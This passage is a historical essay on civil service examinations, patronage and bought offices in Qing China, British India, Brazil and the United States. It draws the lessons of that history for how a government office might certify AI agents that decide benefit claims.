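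Some of the benefit may have been legitimate, because an examiner who had read a man's work knew something about him. But an examiner who benefits from the later success of those he passes has a reason to want them to succeed. Similarly, staff who have certified an AI agent may defend it when complaints arrive, since its failure would reflect on them. A simple precaution is to have different people decide whether to certify an agent, where to use it and whether to renew the certificate.

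### Selling passes and selling offices

After the 1657 provincial examination in Jiangnan, the rich region around Nanjing, rumours of corruption spread and writers mocked the examiners in operas. Academia Sinica's *Administrative Punishments for the Case of Malpractice in the Jiangnan Provincial Examination* describes how the Shunzhi emperor ordered an investigation and made all 112 successful candidates resit the examination under his own supervision. Fourteen failed and lost their degrees. The other 98 took another test the following year, and eight more failed. The government executed the chief examiner, his deputy and 17 assistants.

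The retests are more instructive than the executions because they checked the candidates' ability without relying on the accused examiners. Of the 112 candidates, 90 passed twice. Failing did not prove that the other 22 had bribed anyone, since marking was unreliable even in normal years and a man might not do his best work while watched by an emperor who was about to execute his examiners. An able man could also have paid a bribe to be safe and then passed every retest. An authority that suspects somebody has tampered with an AI agent's certification could likewise run the agent on fresh cases under a different examiner, but a second pass would clear only the agent, not the people who first approved it.

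Executions did not end the trade in degrees. According to Bai and Jia's draft, the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu in 1781 for selling them. Bojun, president of the Board of Revenue, was executed in March 1859 over a scandal in the previous year's examination in the prefecture around Beijing. Gabbiani (2016) notes in *Corruption and its Enemies* that no higher official had been executed over an examination in Qing history. Examiners still took the risk, presumably because a degree was worth so much and few of them expected to be caught.

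Meanwhile the state sold credentials legally. Peng collected the careers of 9,380 Qing prefects, the officials in charge of prefectures, from local histories.

| Route into office | Share of Qing prefects |
|---|---|
| Civil service examinations | 57% |
| Separate routes for Manchus, the ruling ethnic group | 23% |
| Purchase | About 13% |
| Inheritance through a father's rank or service | 4% |
| Battlefield promotion, recommendation and similar | About 2% |

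Buyers paid cash, grain, livestock and sometimes warships or camels for academic credentials that opened the way to office. Huang and Yang cite higher figures for Ming officials in general, with 20 to 40 percent gaining their posts through purchase even in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the examinations were most important. The government tended to sell more when the treasury was short of money, even though it executed men for selling degrees privately.

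The examination remained the main route to the highest posts, as more than 90 percent of about 4,200 key Qing officials held the top degree. These figures suggest that the strictness of an examination is little guide to the quality of a government unless one also knows how many people avoided it. They don't show whether men who bought their way in governed worse than those who passed.

### Abolition, and what followed

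China lost a series of wars between 1839 and 1895, and reformers increasingly blamed the examinations, which tested neither engineering nor science. In 1901 the government relaxed the eight-legged form. In January 1904 it approved a plan to phase out the examinations within ten years. Then Japan, which had built modern schools, defeated Russia, and on 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi ended the examinations at every level.

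In the edict, the court justified its hurry by arguing that as long as the examinations existed, students would "trust their good fortune for obtaining the highest degrees" and neglect harder but more useful studies, so new schools could not compete. The court also admitted that the country had too few modern schools and no teachers for modern subjects, so the examinations ended before a replacement was ready. Families who could afford to send a son abroad had an advantage in the new system, and others lost the chance they had been preparing for.

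Bai and Jia's *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2016), the published version of their earlier study, examines the consequences. If lost prospects turned men against the dynasty, the effect should have been strongest in prefectures with many places per head, because their inhabitants had lost the most. Bai and Jia compared 262 prefectures before and after September 1905, using the same difference-in-differences method that others applied to the Song reforms. Their evidence included 1,277 registered members of revolutionary groups whose home prefectures they could trace.

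The draft finds that, after abolition, a prefecture with about twice as many places per head as another was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a revolutionary, which is nearly half the average probability for 1900 to 1906. It was also about 5 points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended imperial rule. Prefectures with more and fewer places per head had followed similar trends before 1905. Places per head also had no effect on the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, so the high-quota prefectures weren't simply more rebellious.

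The main weakness in the evidence is that the membership lists stop in 1906 and cover only the major groups. The lists would bias the result if the groups had recorded their members more completely in high-quota areas after 1905 than before, but that seems unlikely. Data on the 1911 uprisings, taken from a Japanese newspaper, also show the same pattern. Study abroad produced revolutionaries too, but its influence did not change when the examinations ended, so it can't explain the result.

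Surviving biographies of leaders of the largest revolutionary group include 32 men who had received only a traditional education. Twelve joined before the examinations were abolished in 1905, and 20 joined afterwards. The numbers are small and cover only prominent men, but they count against the view that years of Confucian study had made people loyal. The hope of office, which abolition removed, seems to have done at least as much to keep them from rebelling.

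### A fixed test for changing work

The syllabus changed more than its critics claimed. Ming officials removed poetry in 1370, and the Qing court restored it in 1756 and began to require all five classics in 1787. Examiners set policy questions on the calendar and mathematical harmonics, and De Weerdt finds liberal economics in the examinations by the nineteenth century. But the essay on the classics remained throughout, even as the government came to need people who understood railways, modern weapons and foreign trade. The examinations did not cause all of China's defeats, and Kirkpatrick and Xu raise the possibility that people later mistook the essay for a cause of the system's failure when it was a symptom.

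Graduates' careers would not have revealed that the examination no longer selected the right people, since men with high scores continued to reach high office. The evidence came from outside the examination system, when China lost battles.

An AI agent certified to decide benefit claims could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a legislature changes how the office must treat a claimant's housing costs, but the examiners keep using last year's cases. The agent will pass every time and miscalculate real payments. Examiners can prevent this by drawing new cases from current files and letting the certificate lapse whenever a change in the law affects the task. Scores from different years will then be harder to compare, though keeping a small set of secret cases unchanged would allow some comparison.

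People who have prepared for a test will object to replacing it. In the 1660s, the regents for the young Kangxi emperor dropped the requirement to use the eight-legged form, and scholars who had spent their careers mastering it were so angry that the government restored it within a few years. Companies that have tuned their products to a particular test would have a similar reason to defend it. Disappointing these companies is much less dangerous than disappointing two million candidates, so a government can replace a test for software more often than the Qing court replaced its own. An office that may have to withdraw an agent's certificate at short notice should keep enough officials who can decide claims without the agent.

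## British India: replacing patronage with open competition

When China abolished its examinations in 1905, Britain had been choosing officials for India by examination for fifty years. Greenway traces the idea to the Chinese. Historians of China can rarely compare examined officials with men who reached the same job another way, but in British India, patronage appointees and examined officers ran districts during the same years, and the government kept records of how both groups performed.

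### How the directors gave away offices

The East India Company was a trading company that came to govern much of India. From about 1714, a post in its civil service required a nomination from one of its directors. *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance* (Robertson, 2026) cites estimates that about 23 percent of nominees were relatives of a director and another 55 percent came from directors' wider social circles. One director found places for nearly all of his nineteen children. Some nominations sold on an informal market for as much as £3,500, more than $400,000 in today's money.

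Patronage had defenders. A director, like the Song officials who recommended candidates, might know something about a nominee's character. Critics predicted that examinations would bring in clever men who lacked "integrity, judgment, good sense".

The reform replaced a system in which the directors nominated candidates, who then had to pass qualifying examinations. From 1806, nominees had to attend the Company's college at Haileybury, near London. *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* describes a two-year course with an examination at the end of each of the four terms. A student who failed an examination lost the term, and one who lost two terms in a row, or three in all, had to leave.

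Parliament adopted competitive selection in the Company's charter of 1833, but the directors evaded the clause and went on nominating for another twenty years because each nomination was a valuable gift they could give. In 1853 Parliament took away their right to nominate, which was harder to evade, although a last group of nominees entered Haileybury in 1856.

### Macaulay's examination

A committee under Thomas Babington Macaulay, a historian and politician who had served in India, designed the new examination, which candidates first sat in 1855. The committee proposed a total of 6,875 marks for the examination.

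| Subject | Marks |
|---|---|
| English composition, history and literature | 1,500 |
| Mathematics | 1,000 |
| Greek | 750 |
| Latin | 750 |
| Natural sciences | 500 |
| Moral sciences (philosophy and logic) | 500 |
| French, German, Italian, Sanskrit, Arabic | 375 each |

Candidates chose their own subjects, and the committee expected nobody to earn even half the available marks. The examination left out India's everyday languages and its law because the committee expected most candidates to fail and did not want them to regret spending years on Bengali they would never use. It also believed that a young man who excelled at what all his ablest rivals were attempting would generally excel at other things.

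The first of these reasons for leaving out job-specific subjects does not apply to AI, because no one has wasted their youth preparing when an AI agent is rejected.

The committee also wanted to reward depth, so it gave a candidate "no credit at all" for a subject in which he was "a mere smatterer". This made it pointless to pick up a few easy marks in many subjects. If the cutoff were 20 percent, to take a hypothetical figure, a candidate who scored 15 percent in each of the five subjects worth 375 marks would lose all 281 of his marks. A candidate who scored 75 percent in just one of them, German, would keep the same total.

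The examination did not require competence in every subject, since a candidate could ignore Greek or mathematics. An AI agent that handles benefits claims can't choose its claims this way. If it did well on pensions and badly on disability, a high total would hide the problem, so it would need a minimum mark for each kind of claim.

Macaulay's committee had declared it "utterly impossible" for cramming to beat real learning if the examiners were good. By May 1865, members of Parliament were less sure. In a parliamentary debate that month, recorded in Hansard, Arthur Mills called for limiting each candidate to three or four subjects. He quoted a headmaster who complained that candidates won high marks in English literature after reading nothing but a manual. Another member, Baillie Cochrane, read out a question about the structure of the eye in birds, snails or spiders and asked what it had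 to do with governing India. About a third of successful candidates in 1865 had studied with special crammers. By 1874 about 84 percent had, typically for more than a year.

Some complaints were about the recruits' backgrounds rather than about learning. Mills also pointed out that the share of recruits from Oxford and Cambridge had fallen from 70 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1863. Charles Neate wanted India's rulers to have friends and relations among Britain's rulers, and objected to recruits from "odd corners of the world". He objected partly because the examination let in people whom patronage would have kept out.

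### Probation and the second set of tests

Candidates who succeeded in the open competition became probationers. The committee wanted them to spend one or two years studying the subjects it had kept out of the first examination: Indian history, law, finance and languages. But from 1855 to 1857 India was so short of officers that the authorities largely dropped this stage. A settled system began in 1859, with a year of study and a further examination. In 1865 probation was extended to two years, with repeated tests. Probationers at first had to qualify in two Indian languages, but from 1872 they needed only one.

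Marks in the later tests determined a man's seniority, and both promotion and access to pensions depended strictly on seniority. This gave him a reason to keep working after he had won his place. The committee thought a good result might let him retire to England at 47 instead of after 50.

This kind of probation tested knowledge, not conduct in office. A probationer who knew Hindu law might still be lazy or unjust once he was in charge of a district. The committee also expected very few men to fail. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a second written test. A trial on real claims, with an official checking each decision before it takes effect, would show much more about its conduct.

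### Comparing the two kinds of officer

Robertson collected the records of officers who headed districts in Bengal, Bombay, Madras and the Northwest Provinces between 1846 and 1885. A district officer collected the land tax, controlled the police and the criminal courts, and represented the government in almost everything else. The data cover about 3,170 district-years (one district in one year), and examined officers were in charge in 18 percent of them.

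Examined officers took over gradually as the older men left, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix their effect with everything else that changed in India. Robertson instead used this model:

outcome = *b* × examined + district effect + year effect + unexplained remainder

"Examined" is 1 if the officer came in through the competition and 0 if he came in through patronage. The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, such as poor soil, and the year effect removes anything that affected all districts at once. *b* is the average remaining gap between the two kinds of officer. Only years in which both kinds held districts help to estimate it.

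| Outcome | Under patronage officers | Difference under examined officers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors commended the officer | 25% of years | +17.6 points | Yes |
| Share of land tax collected | 94% | +0.6 points | No |
| Estimated value of defaulters' property sold (Madras only) | 20,900 rupees | +20,700 rupees | Marginally |
| Famine, according to the *Imperial Gazetteer* | 9% of years | −3.2 points | No |
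| Famine, according to a 1968 history | 16% of years | −5.6 points | Yes |

Officers recruited by competition were commended at a rate about 70 percent higher than patronage officers. The commendations reflect the judgement of superiors in Bengal and, for a few years, the Northwest Provinces. Because promotion went by seniority, many of those superiors must have been patronage appointees themselves, so they had no obvious reason to favour the newcomers.

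The property sales are harder to interpret. Robertson takes them as a sign of efficiency, because the government recovered its debts and could settle new tenants on the land. But a villager who lost his property to a more energetic collector might have thought the collector harsh. Similarly, an AI agent that recovers more overpaid benefits than officials do may be more accurate, or it may be harsher.

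Both sources estimate about a third fewer famines, but they disagree on whether the result could be chance. An able officer could plausibly have organised relief early enough to stop a shortage becoming a famine. However, these estimates are not enough to support Robertson's suggestion that the selection of officers explains much of India's famine era.

Examined officers do not seem to have had easier districts. Robertson found no significant difference between the two groups in rainfall, drought, railway connections or tax owed, and the seniority rule left little room for sending the new men to the best places. Age is a more serious difficulty. In any given year the examined officers were mostly the younger men, because patronage recruitment had stopped, and youth may have made them more energetic or less experienced. The comparison also covers both selection and training, so some of the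 gap may reflect the difference between Haileybury and the new probation.

Robertson also tries to isolate nepotism by looking for officers who shared a surname with a director. Among these officers, the patronage appointees left about 40,000 rupees more tax uncollected each year than the examined men. But patronage officers with directors' surnames collected tax no worse than other patronage officers, and superiors commended them slightly more often. The gap comes from the unusually good record of a few examined men who happened to have those surnames and who make up little more than 1 percent of the data. The gap is therefore weak evidence that directors' relatives performed worse than the directors' other nominees.

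### The men who barely passed

Officers chosen by examination varied a great deal. In some early years the authorities were so short of men that they took more than 40 or 50 percent of examinees. Nearly a fifth of those selected between 1855 and 1879 ranked too low in their year's competition to have won a place in any year from 1864 onwards.

Robertson therefore let the gap in commendations depend on the entrance score. In percentage points, the estimate is:

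advantage over a patronage officer = 1.04 × entrance score − 12

An officer near the bottom of the examined group, with 19 percent of the marks, comes out about 8 points ahead of a patronage appointee, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 points behind to 20 points ahead. An officer near the top, with 34.5 percent, comes out about 24 points ahead, with an interval from 6 to 42 points ahead. Robertson concludes that the low scorers were statistically indistinguishable from patronage appointees.

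This does not prove that the two groups were equal. The estimate for low scorers is positive, and the slope of 1.04 is too uncertain to rule out a flat line. The famine figures show the same pattern more clearly. Famine was about 1 point less likely under low scorers than under patronage officers in either source, a negligible difference, but under high scorers it was 5 points less likely in one source and 10 in the other. Some of the weakest recruits probably also went to India in the years when the authorities skipped probation, so lack of training may explain part of their record.

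Entrance scores predicted performance in later study better than performance at work. Among men who took the further examinations from 1859 to 1879, each extra percentage point at entrance was associated with 0.73 more points in the later tests, and the relationship was about as strong for the weak intake as for the rest. Cramming had evidently not made the marks meaningless. But the later tests were also written examinations, so men who did well in one would tend to do well in the other.

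### What the examination missed in Indian candidates

The competition was open to all British subjects, but the government held no examination in India until 1922, so candidates from India had to travel to London and compete in subjects that British schools taught. In 1863, Satyendranath Tagore became the first Indian to succeed. Robertson identifies Indian recruits by surname, and they make up about 1 percent of those selected up to 1879, or about ten men.

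Robertson reports that these men later scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than their British colleagues in the further tests, a gap of 22.55 percentage points. That is too high to be an average. In languages, the corresponding gap is 55 points on top of a British mean of 64, which would give the Indian recruits 119 percent. The figure matches a model in which the gap narrows as the entrance score rises:

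gap in later marks = 22.55 − 0.566 × entrance score

So 22.55 is the gap for a hypothetical recruit who scored zero at entrance. At the average entrance score of 24.1 percent, the gap is 8.9 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

The smaller figure still supports the charge that the examination underrated Indians. If an Indian could expect to do better afterwards than a British candidate with the same entrance score, a single cut-off would exclude some Indians who were more promising than the weakest British recruits. The Indians' advantage was largest in languages, which some of them had presumably spoken since childhood, but this was relevant to the job because a district officer needed to understand the people he governed. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the comparison includes only ten men, and it reflects test marks rather than work in a district.

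A certifier of AI agents should check for the same fault. Two agents built in different ways could score equally but make very different numbers of errors on real claims, perhaps because the test favours one agent's way of writing. The only remedy is to compare scores with later errors separately for each kind of system.

### Does the result hold today?

India still recruits officials by examination, but some of the best recent evidence on whether people with better exam results do better work comes from Brazil, where state judges must pass several papers, most of them marked blind. Because these judges often move between courts, Dahis, Schiavon and Scot (2025), in *Selecting Top Bureaucrats*, can separate a fast judge from a court with easy cases. Differences between judges account for at least 23 percent of the variation in the number of cases decided.

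In an earlier draft, Dahis, Schiavon and Scot (2021) matched 2,881 judges to their examination results and compared those who had entered through the same competition. Judges in the top fifth decided about 21 percent more cases than those in the bottom fifth, and the three groups in between decided roughly 13 to 18 percent more. The people who only just got in were thus noticeably less productive, even though there were often more than a hundred candidates for each post.

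The draft also analyses the six parts of the examination separately for 619 judges. Only the paper that asks candidates to write a judgment in an imaginary civil case clearly predicted output. It carried 15 percent of the final mark under the rules in force since 2009, half as much as the general written paper. Macaulay's committee had relied on general education, whereas this result supports testing the work itself. But civil judgments are only part of a judge's work, and the equivalent paper on a criminal case was a much weaker predictor.

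Speed also doesn't show that a judge's decisions were just, and the researchers had no data on how often higher courts overturned them. They found that fast judges held more hearings, which makes it less likely that they were deciding cases carelessly. An office certifying an AI agent should require stronger evidence that its decisions are sound, because software can decide large numbers of cases quickly and badly.

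Probation protects the public only if someone is willing to end an appointment. Brazilian judges serve two years on probation before they gain tenure, but very few fail, according to people in the judiciary whom Dahis and colleagues consulted.

Brazil also provides modern evidence on patronage. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) followed about two million local council candidates and campaign donors. They compared supporters of mayoral candidates who narrowly won with supporters of those who narrowly lost, because luck largely decides close elections. Over the next four years, 22.5 percent of the losers' supporters held a public job on average, and the winners' supporters were 10.5 percentage points more likely to hold one.

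The evidence is against one possible argument for patronage, that mayors know their own supporters and can pick the good ones. When a party lost the following election, its supporters' advantage in public employment fell sharply, which would be surprising if the mayor had hired them for their talent. The less competent supporters also gained most. Among council candidates, backing the winner helped those in the top third of previous private earnings 38 percent less than those in the bottom third. Earnings and education are only rough measures of competence, and Colonnelli and colleagues did not measure how well anyone did the job.

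About two-thirds of the effect came from posts that required no examination. The American reform of 1883 had a similar weakness. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) found that it encouraged hiring in exempt posts. But in Brazil, a mayor's supporters were also 21 percent more likely to hold posts that did require an examination. Some may have applied more often. Others may have had help, since journalists have caught local officials handing out answers in advance, swapping papers and changing the list of winners.

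### Favourites and weak rivals

A patron may not need to tamper with examination papers if he can choose who sits the examination. Britain's own civil service had this problem after 1855, when the government set up a Civil Service Commission to test recruits but let ministers and departments go on nominating them. Departments did not have to hold competitions, and they usually limited any they held to a few nominees. A patron could therefore enter his favourite against two men who were sure to do worse. People joked about the "Treasury idiots", two men the Treasury was said to keep for this purpose. An order of 1870 opened most departments to general competition.

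Even reformers used connections. In 1840 Macaulay lobbied to get his brother-in-law, Charles Trevelyan, a job at the Treasury. Greenway recounts that Trevelyan later applied Macaulay's ideas to the home civil service.

A patron who chooses the candidates can decide the result of an examination even if the marking is honest. If a department draws three people at random from the usual applicants and appoints the one with the highest score, the winner's score will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the patron instead enters the person he wants against two certain losers, that person wins, and the examination has no effect on who is appointed.

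An AI vendor can make its agent look capable by showing that it beats two outdated products. A ministry that favours a supplier could do the same for that supplier's system by inviting only weak competitors to a trial. An independent examiner should therefore choose the comparison systems.

### Where to put the pass mark

A fixed pass mark prevents a favourite from winning merely because his rivals are weak, but only if the mark is high enough. The Indian examination had no fixed pass mark in its early years. The authorities filled as many places as they needed, and the lowest successful score fell when India needed more men. An office with a large backlog of claims would be tempted to accept a weaker AI agent for the same reason, so it should set the pass mark before it sees any agent's score.

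The pass mark should also depend on who would otherwise do the work. In British India that was a director's nominee, and in a benefits office it is the present staff. A cautious rule is to pass an agent only if even the low end of its estimated performance range is better than the alternative. Robertson's high scorers pass, because their range starts at 6 points better than patronage. The low scorers fail despite their genuine certificates. Their range starts at 5 points worse, so the evidence does not show that they governed better than the directors' nominees.

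Setting a mark in this way requires evidence about candidates above and below it. Dahis and colleagues could not say whether Brazil's pass mark was too high or too low, because they had data only on people who had passed. The shortage of officers in the 1850s gave Robertson a rare chance to study men who would have been rejected in a stricter year. A benefits office can get the same kind of evidence without putting claimants at risk by running low-scoring agents on closed cases and counting their errors. If agents that score 70 make as few serious errors as agents that score 90, raising the pass mark from 70 to 90 will not protect claimants, and the office needs a different test.

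## The United States: examinations and the jobs exempt from them

In 1883 Congress required examinations for some federal jobs and left the others to patronage. Patronage flourished in the exempt posts, much as it later did in Brazil.

### The spoils system and the Pendleton Act

Before 1883, the party that won the presidency handed out federal jobs to its supporters under what was called the spoils system. Party bosses often took back part of each salary as a "political assessment". Reformers complained most about the Customs Service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. Its work took some skill, since an appraiser had to know foreign prices to catch an importer who undervalued a shipment. Moreira and Pérez quote a commission that investigated the port of New York in 1877 and found clerks who "performed no duties at all". The city's chamber of commerce estimated the loss of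 revenue at 40 percent, though it may have overstated the problem.

In July 1881 a man who thought his campaign work had earned him a diplomatic post shot President James Garfield, who died that September. The Republicans lost the House of Representatives in 1882 and expected to lose the presidency too. They backed a reform bill by George Pendleton, a Democratic senator, partly because it might protect the Republicans already in federal jobs.

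The Pendleton Act required open, competitive examinations for the posts it "classified". The appointing officer had to choose from the four highest scorers, a number reduced to three in 1888. A bipartisan Civil Service Commission oversaw the system, local boards marked the papers blind, and examiners could not ask about politics. The tests were more practical than Macaulay's examination for India. Applicants for clerk posts did bookkeeping, and applicants for gauger posts took measurements.

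The act did not give anyone tenure, so a new administration could still dismiss a classified clerk, but it had to pick the replacement from the top of the list. At first, the act covered only about a tenth of federal jobs. In the Customs Service, it applied to jobs paying at least $900 a year in the 11 districts with 50 or more employees. The collector who ran each district remained a political appointee.

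### Better staff, but no measurable saving

Moreira and Pérez compared these 11 districts with smaller ones before and after 1883, using the same difference-in-differences method as the studies of China. They found many employees in earlier censuses and so learned their previous occupations. The two groups had followed similar trends before the act, and no district seems to have kept its staff below 50 to avoid the act.

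| Outcome | Estimated effect of the act |
|---|---|
| New recruits to examined posts with a professional background | +9 percentage points, from under 10% |
| New recruits to examined posts with an unskilled occupation or none | −11 points |
| Employees gone within two years | −12.6 points, compared with 47% in the other districts |
| Total expenses | No significant change |
| Total revenue | No significant change |
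| Revenue per dollar spent | No significant change |
| Employees in exempt posts | +18 points, from under 15% |
| New recruits in exempt posts | +26 points |

The examinations changed who got the examined jobs. They also made those jobs more secure, even though no rule prohibited dismissal. Turnover fell sharply around changes of party in the White House and hardly at all in other years, presumably because a party gains little by dismissing a clerk if it can't give the job to a supporter.

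Reformers had expected better staff to collect more money at less expense, but there is no sign that this happened. The estimates rule out a fall in expenses of more than 17 percent and a rise in revenue of more than 21 percent, but a gain of 10 percent in either could have gone undetected. They cast serious doubt on the Civil Service Commission's claim that the reform had cut the cost of collection by about a quarter. Revenue per dollar spent is also a narrow measure, because an honest appraiser sometimes has to charge an importer less.

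### Below the $900 line

The growth of exempt posts may explain much of the disappointment. Jobs paying less than $900 were exempt, so a collector could still use them to reward supporters. Examined posts fell by about 20 percent, an estimate that narrowly misses statistical significance, while exempt posts rose by 62 percent. The office in Burlington, Vermont, had 21 examined posts when President Cleveland's appointee took charge and three by March 1888. The Civil Service Commission complained that offices could take employees out of the examined grades by cutting their pay or changing their job titles.

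Congress gave the Customs Service a fixed budget, so a district could spend what it saved on examined posts on other jobs. For example, the salary of one $1,200 clerk could pay two men $600 each, neither of whom had to take an examination. Before the reform, people in these low-paid jobs were less likely to have had a profession and more likely to be illiterate.

The act also didn't change how collectors were appointed. To test whether the individual collector mattered, Moreira and Pérez looked at 33 collectors who died in office, since a district's results are unlikely to cause a collector's death. Districts' expenses varied 76 percent more around these deaths than usual. The evidence that revenue per dollar spent also varied more was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

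In the version published in 2024, Moreira and Pérez call the act's incomplete coverage of jobs "key for this partial success". That is plausible, though their evidence is indirect. They show that hiring into exempt jobs grew and that the people hired into them had weaker backgrounds, but they don't measure how much money the shift cost.

### One examination for 118 occupations

Later governments extended the examined service, and by 1896 only 63 customs employees remained outside it. But an examination can lose importance when agencies are free to hire in other ways. From 1955 the Civil Service Commission ran a general test for college graduates, and in 1974 it replaced this with the Professional and Administrative Career Examination, or PACE. Applicants for 118 entry-level occupations, from bond sales to outdoor recreation, all sat the same written paper, which tested deduction, induction,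 judgement, numerical ability and verbal comprehension.

A candidate needed a rating of 70 to pass the PACE, but many needed 90 to be hired, because agencies had to choose from the three highest-rated people available and competition was intense. In *Luevano v. Campbell*, the court opinion on the examination, Green found that only 4.9 percent of those who took it between 1976 and 1980 were appointed. Green also noted that an agency could fill a job without the PACE list by promoting or transferring an existing employee.

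The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, has published figures on how often agencies hired in other ways. They appear in an article by Peters, a senior adviser at OPM, in *Restoring Merit With the Right Civil Service Exam*. In fiscal 1978, only 7,587 of the government's 152,771 competitive hires, or 5 percent, came through PACE. Even in the 118 occupations that PACE covered, about half the staff had entered through neither PACE nor its predecessor.

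Most of the other 95 percent had passed what the government called an "unassembled examination", in which an official rated the candidate's education and experience from the application form. The law did not exempt these jobs from examination. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains that a competitive process may consist of a written test or an evaluation of education and experience. A government could therefore truthfully say that it hired by examination even if most of its recruits never sat a test.

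### Adverse impact and the Luevano decree

In 1979 Angel Luevano and other candidates who had failed PACE sued OPM, arguing that the test discriminated against black and Hispanic applicants. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision, an employer whose test excluded one group at a higher rate than another (an "adverse impact") had to show that the test was related to the job, even if no one had intended to discriminate.

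The results for 1978 appear in the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Background Memorandum Regarding the Settlement of the PACE Case* (1981), which the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote. The added points in the table went to veterans and to people with excellent college grades.

| Result | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who took the test | 45,539 | 6,488 | 2,694 |
| Scored 70 or more on the test alone | 42.1% | 5.0% | 12.9% |
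| Reached 70 with added points | 46.9% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Reached 90 with added points | 13.2% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

A common way to measure adverse impact is a ratio:

impact ratio = success rate of the group ÷ success rate of white candidates

On the test alone, 42.1% of white candidates scored at least 70, compared with 12.9% of Hispanic candidates and 5.0% of black candidates. The ratio to the white rate was 0.31 for Hispanic candidates and 0.12 for black candidates, and a ratio below 0.80 counts as adverse impact. White candidates were about 20 times as likely as black candidates to reach 90, the rating that often decided who got a job.

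The two sides settled before trial, and no court decided whether PACE was lawful. Under the consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, OPM agreed to phase out PACE within three years and develop separate examinations for particular jobs or groups of jobs. According to the Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025), OPM instead abolished PACE immediately.

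The case for the decree rested on both the gap in scores and doubts about whether the test measured what the jobs required. OPM had compared scores with job performance in only four of the 118 occupations. For the others it relied on construct validity, arguing that the test measured abilities that all the jobs needed. In a case about the earlier graduate test, an appeals court had already pointed out that measuring an ability accurately doesn't prove that the job requires it. The plaintiffs' lawyers compared the use of PACE to a company filling a hundred kinds of white-collar job by ranking applicants on a test for graduate school. They thought job-specific tests would find better employees and exclude fewer minority candidates.

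The government now argues that PACE worked and that the decree failed. OPM reported in 1979 that people with higher PACE scores performed better at work. In the decade after the settlement, OPM tried six replacement tests, and the most valid ones also had the greatest adverse impact. The Justice Department adds that OPM's studies found no overall unfairness to minorities in these tests. A test can predict performance equally well in every group and still exclude one group much more often, for instance because that group had worse schools. The department also argues that the decree unconstitutionally favoured two racial groups.

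The plaintiffs were right that studies of four jobs are weak support for a test used for 118, and the averages that Sackett and colleagues reported favour tests of job knowledge over tests of general ability. But many new graduates have no job knowledge to test, which is a reason to use a general examination for entry-level posts. The replacements' failure also suggests that the plaintiffs were too hopeful about finding tests that were both valid and free of adverse impact.

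Some of the government's criticism of the decree is overstated. The decree's definition of validity allowed studies of groups of jobs and adopted federal guidelines that accept several kinds of evidence. The Justice Department quotes that definition but says the decree required a separate study of test scores and job performance for each of the 118 occupations. According to Green's opinion, the decree was to last five years from the introduction of a replacement test, but Peters writes that it had no end date.

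If an AI agent handled benefit claims, any adverse impact would fall on claimants instead of job candidates. If the agent approved 60 percent of claims from one group and 40 percent from another, the ratio of the approval rates would be 0.67. The office should then check whether the refusals were correct, though the ratio would not prove discrimination, because the groups' circumstances might differ.

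### Grades and self-ratings

The decree created a supposedly temporary route into the jobs that PACE had covered. Called Outstanding Scholar, it let agencies hire graduates without a test if their grade average was at least 3.5 out of 4 or they were in the top tenth of their class. According to Peters, it supplied between a third and nearly half of the recruits to these jobs each year from 1993 to 1997. It was meant to increase minority hiring, but Saldarini (2000), in *Special hiring programs should be scrapped, MSPB says*, reports that in 1997 only one in 10 of its recruits was African-American and one in 14 Hispanic.

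Peters objects that college grades correlate only about 0.20 with job performance and so explain about 4 percent of the differences in performance between employees. As Taylor and Russell pointed out, figures like this can make a useful test look worthless. Even the average test of general mental ability explains less than 10 percent of those differences.

In 1990 OPM introduced a new written test, Administrative Careers with America, along with a questionnaire of more than 150 items on which candidates rated their own experience. Agencies had largely stopped using the written test by the mid-1990s, partly because they feared another lawsuit. The questionnaire remained in use until February 2026. In *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), admits that the questionnaire was an even worse guide to candidates' quality than the written test.

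Similar questionnaires spread far beyond the old PACE jobs. *Beyond the checkbox* (Madison and Menchaca 2025) reports that 90 percent of federal jobs relied on self-assessment. Applicants typically rate their own skill at each part of the job, and software turns the ratings into a score. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate. The least skilled also tend to overrate themselves without meaning to, while some of the best underrate themselves. People who know the unwritten rules call themselves experts at everything and copy key phrases from the job advertisement into their CVs.

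A hypothetical example shows how little a self-rating form may help an office choose among applicants. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants can do the job. Fifteen of these 20 give themselves top marks, and so do 60 of the 80 who can't do it. Of the 75 top scorers, 15 can do the job, which is 20 percent, the same share as among all the applicants. Choosing among the top scorers is therefore no better than choosing among all the applicants at random, and it excludes the five able applicants who rated themselves lower.

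Agencies had practical reasons to use these forms. They received more than 22 million applications a year for at most 300,000 jobs. A questionnaire cost almost nothing, was scored automatically and rarely led to a lawsuit, whereas a validated test could take 18 months and hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop. From 2018, some agencies had experts in the relevant field review CVs and interview applicants by telephone. With this method, managers took less than half as long to choose someone, but it took up too much of the experts' time to spread widely.

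The decree can explain only part of the decline of testing, though OPM blames it. By OPM's own figures, 95 percent of competitive recruits were bypassing PACE before the decree, which applied only to the entry-level jobs that PACE covered. Madison and Menchaca put more weight on cost, tight budgets and the growing variety of government work, though they agree that fear of litigation made agencies cautious.

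### The position in 2026

The Justice Department asked the court to end the decree in March 2025. In the *Joint Motion for Relief Pursuant to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b)(5)* (2025), both sides then agreed that it had "expired by its own terms". The judge granted this motion on 1 August 2025 and dismissed the government's own motion as moot, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luevano v. Ezell*. The judge did not rule on the government's constitutional argument, though OPM's statement that the court "vacated" the decree could suggest that the judge accepted it.

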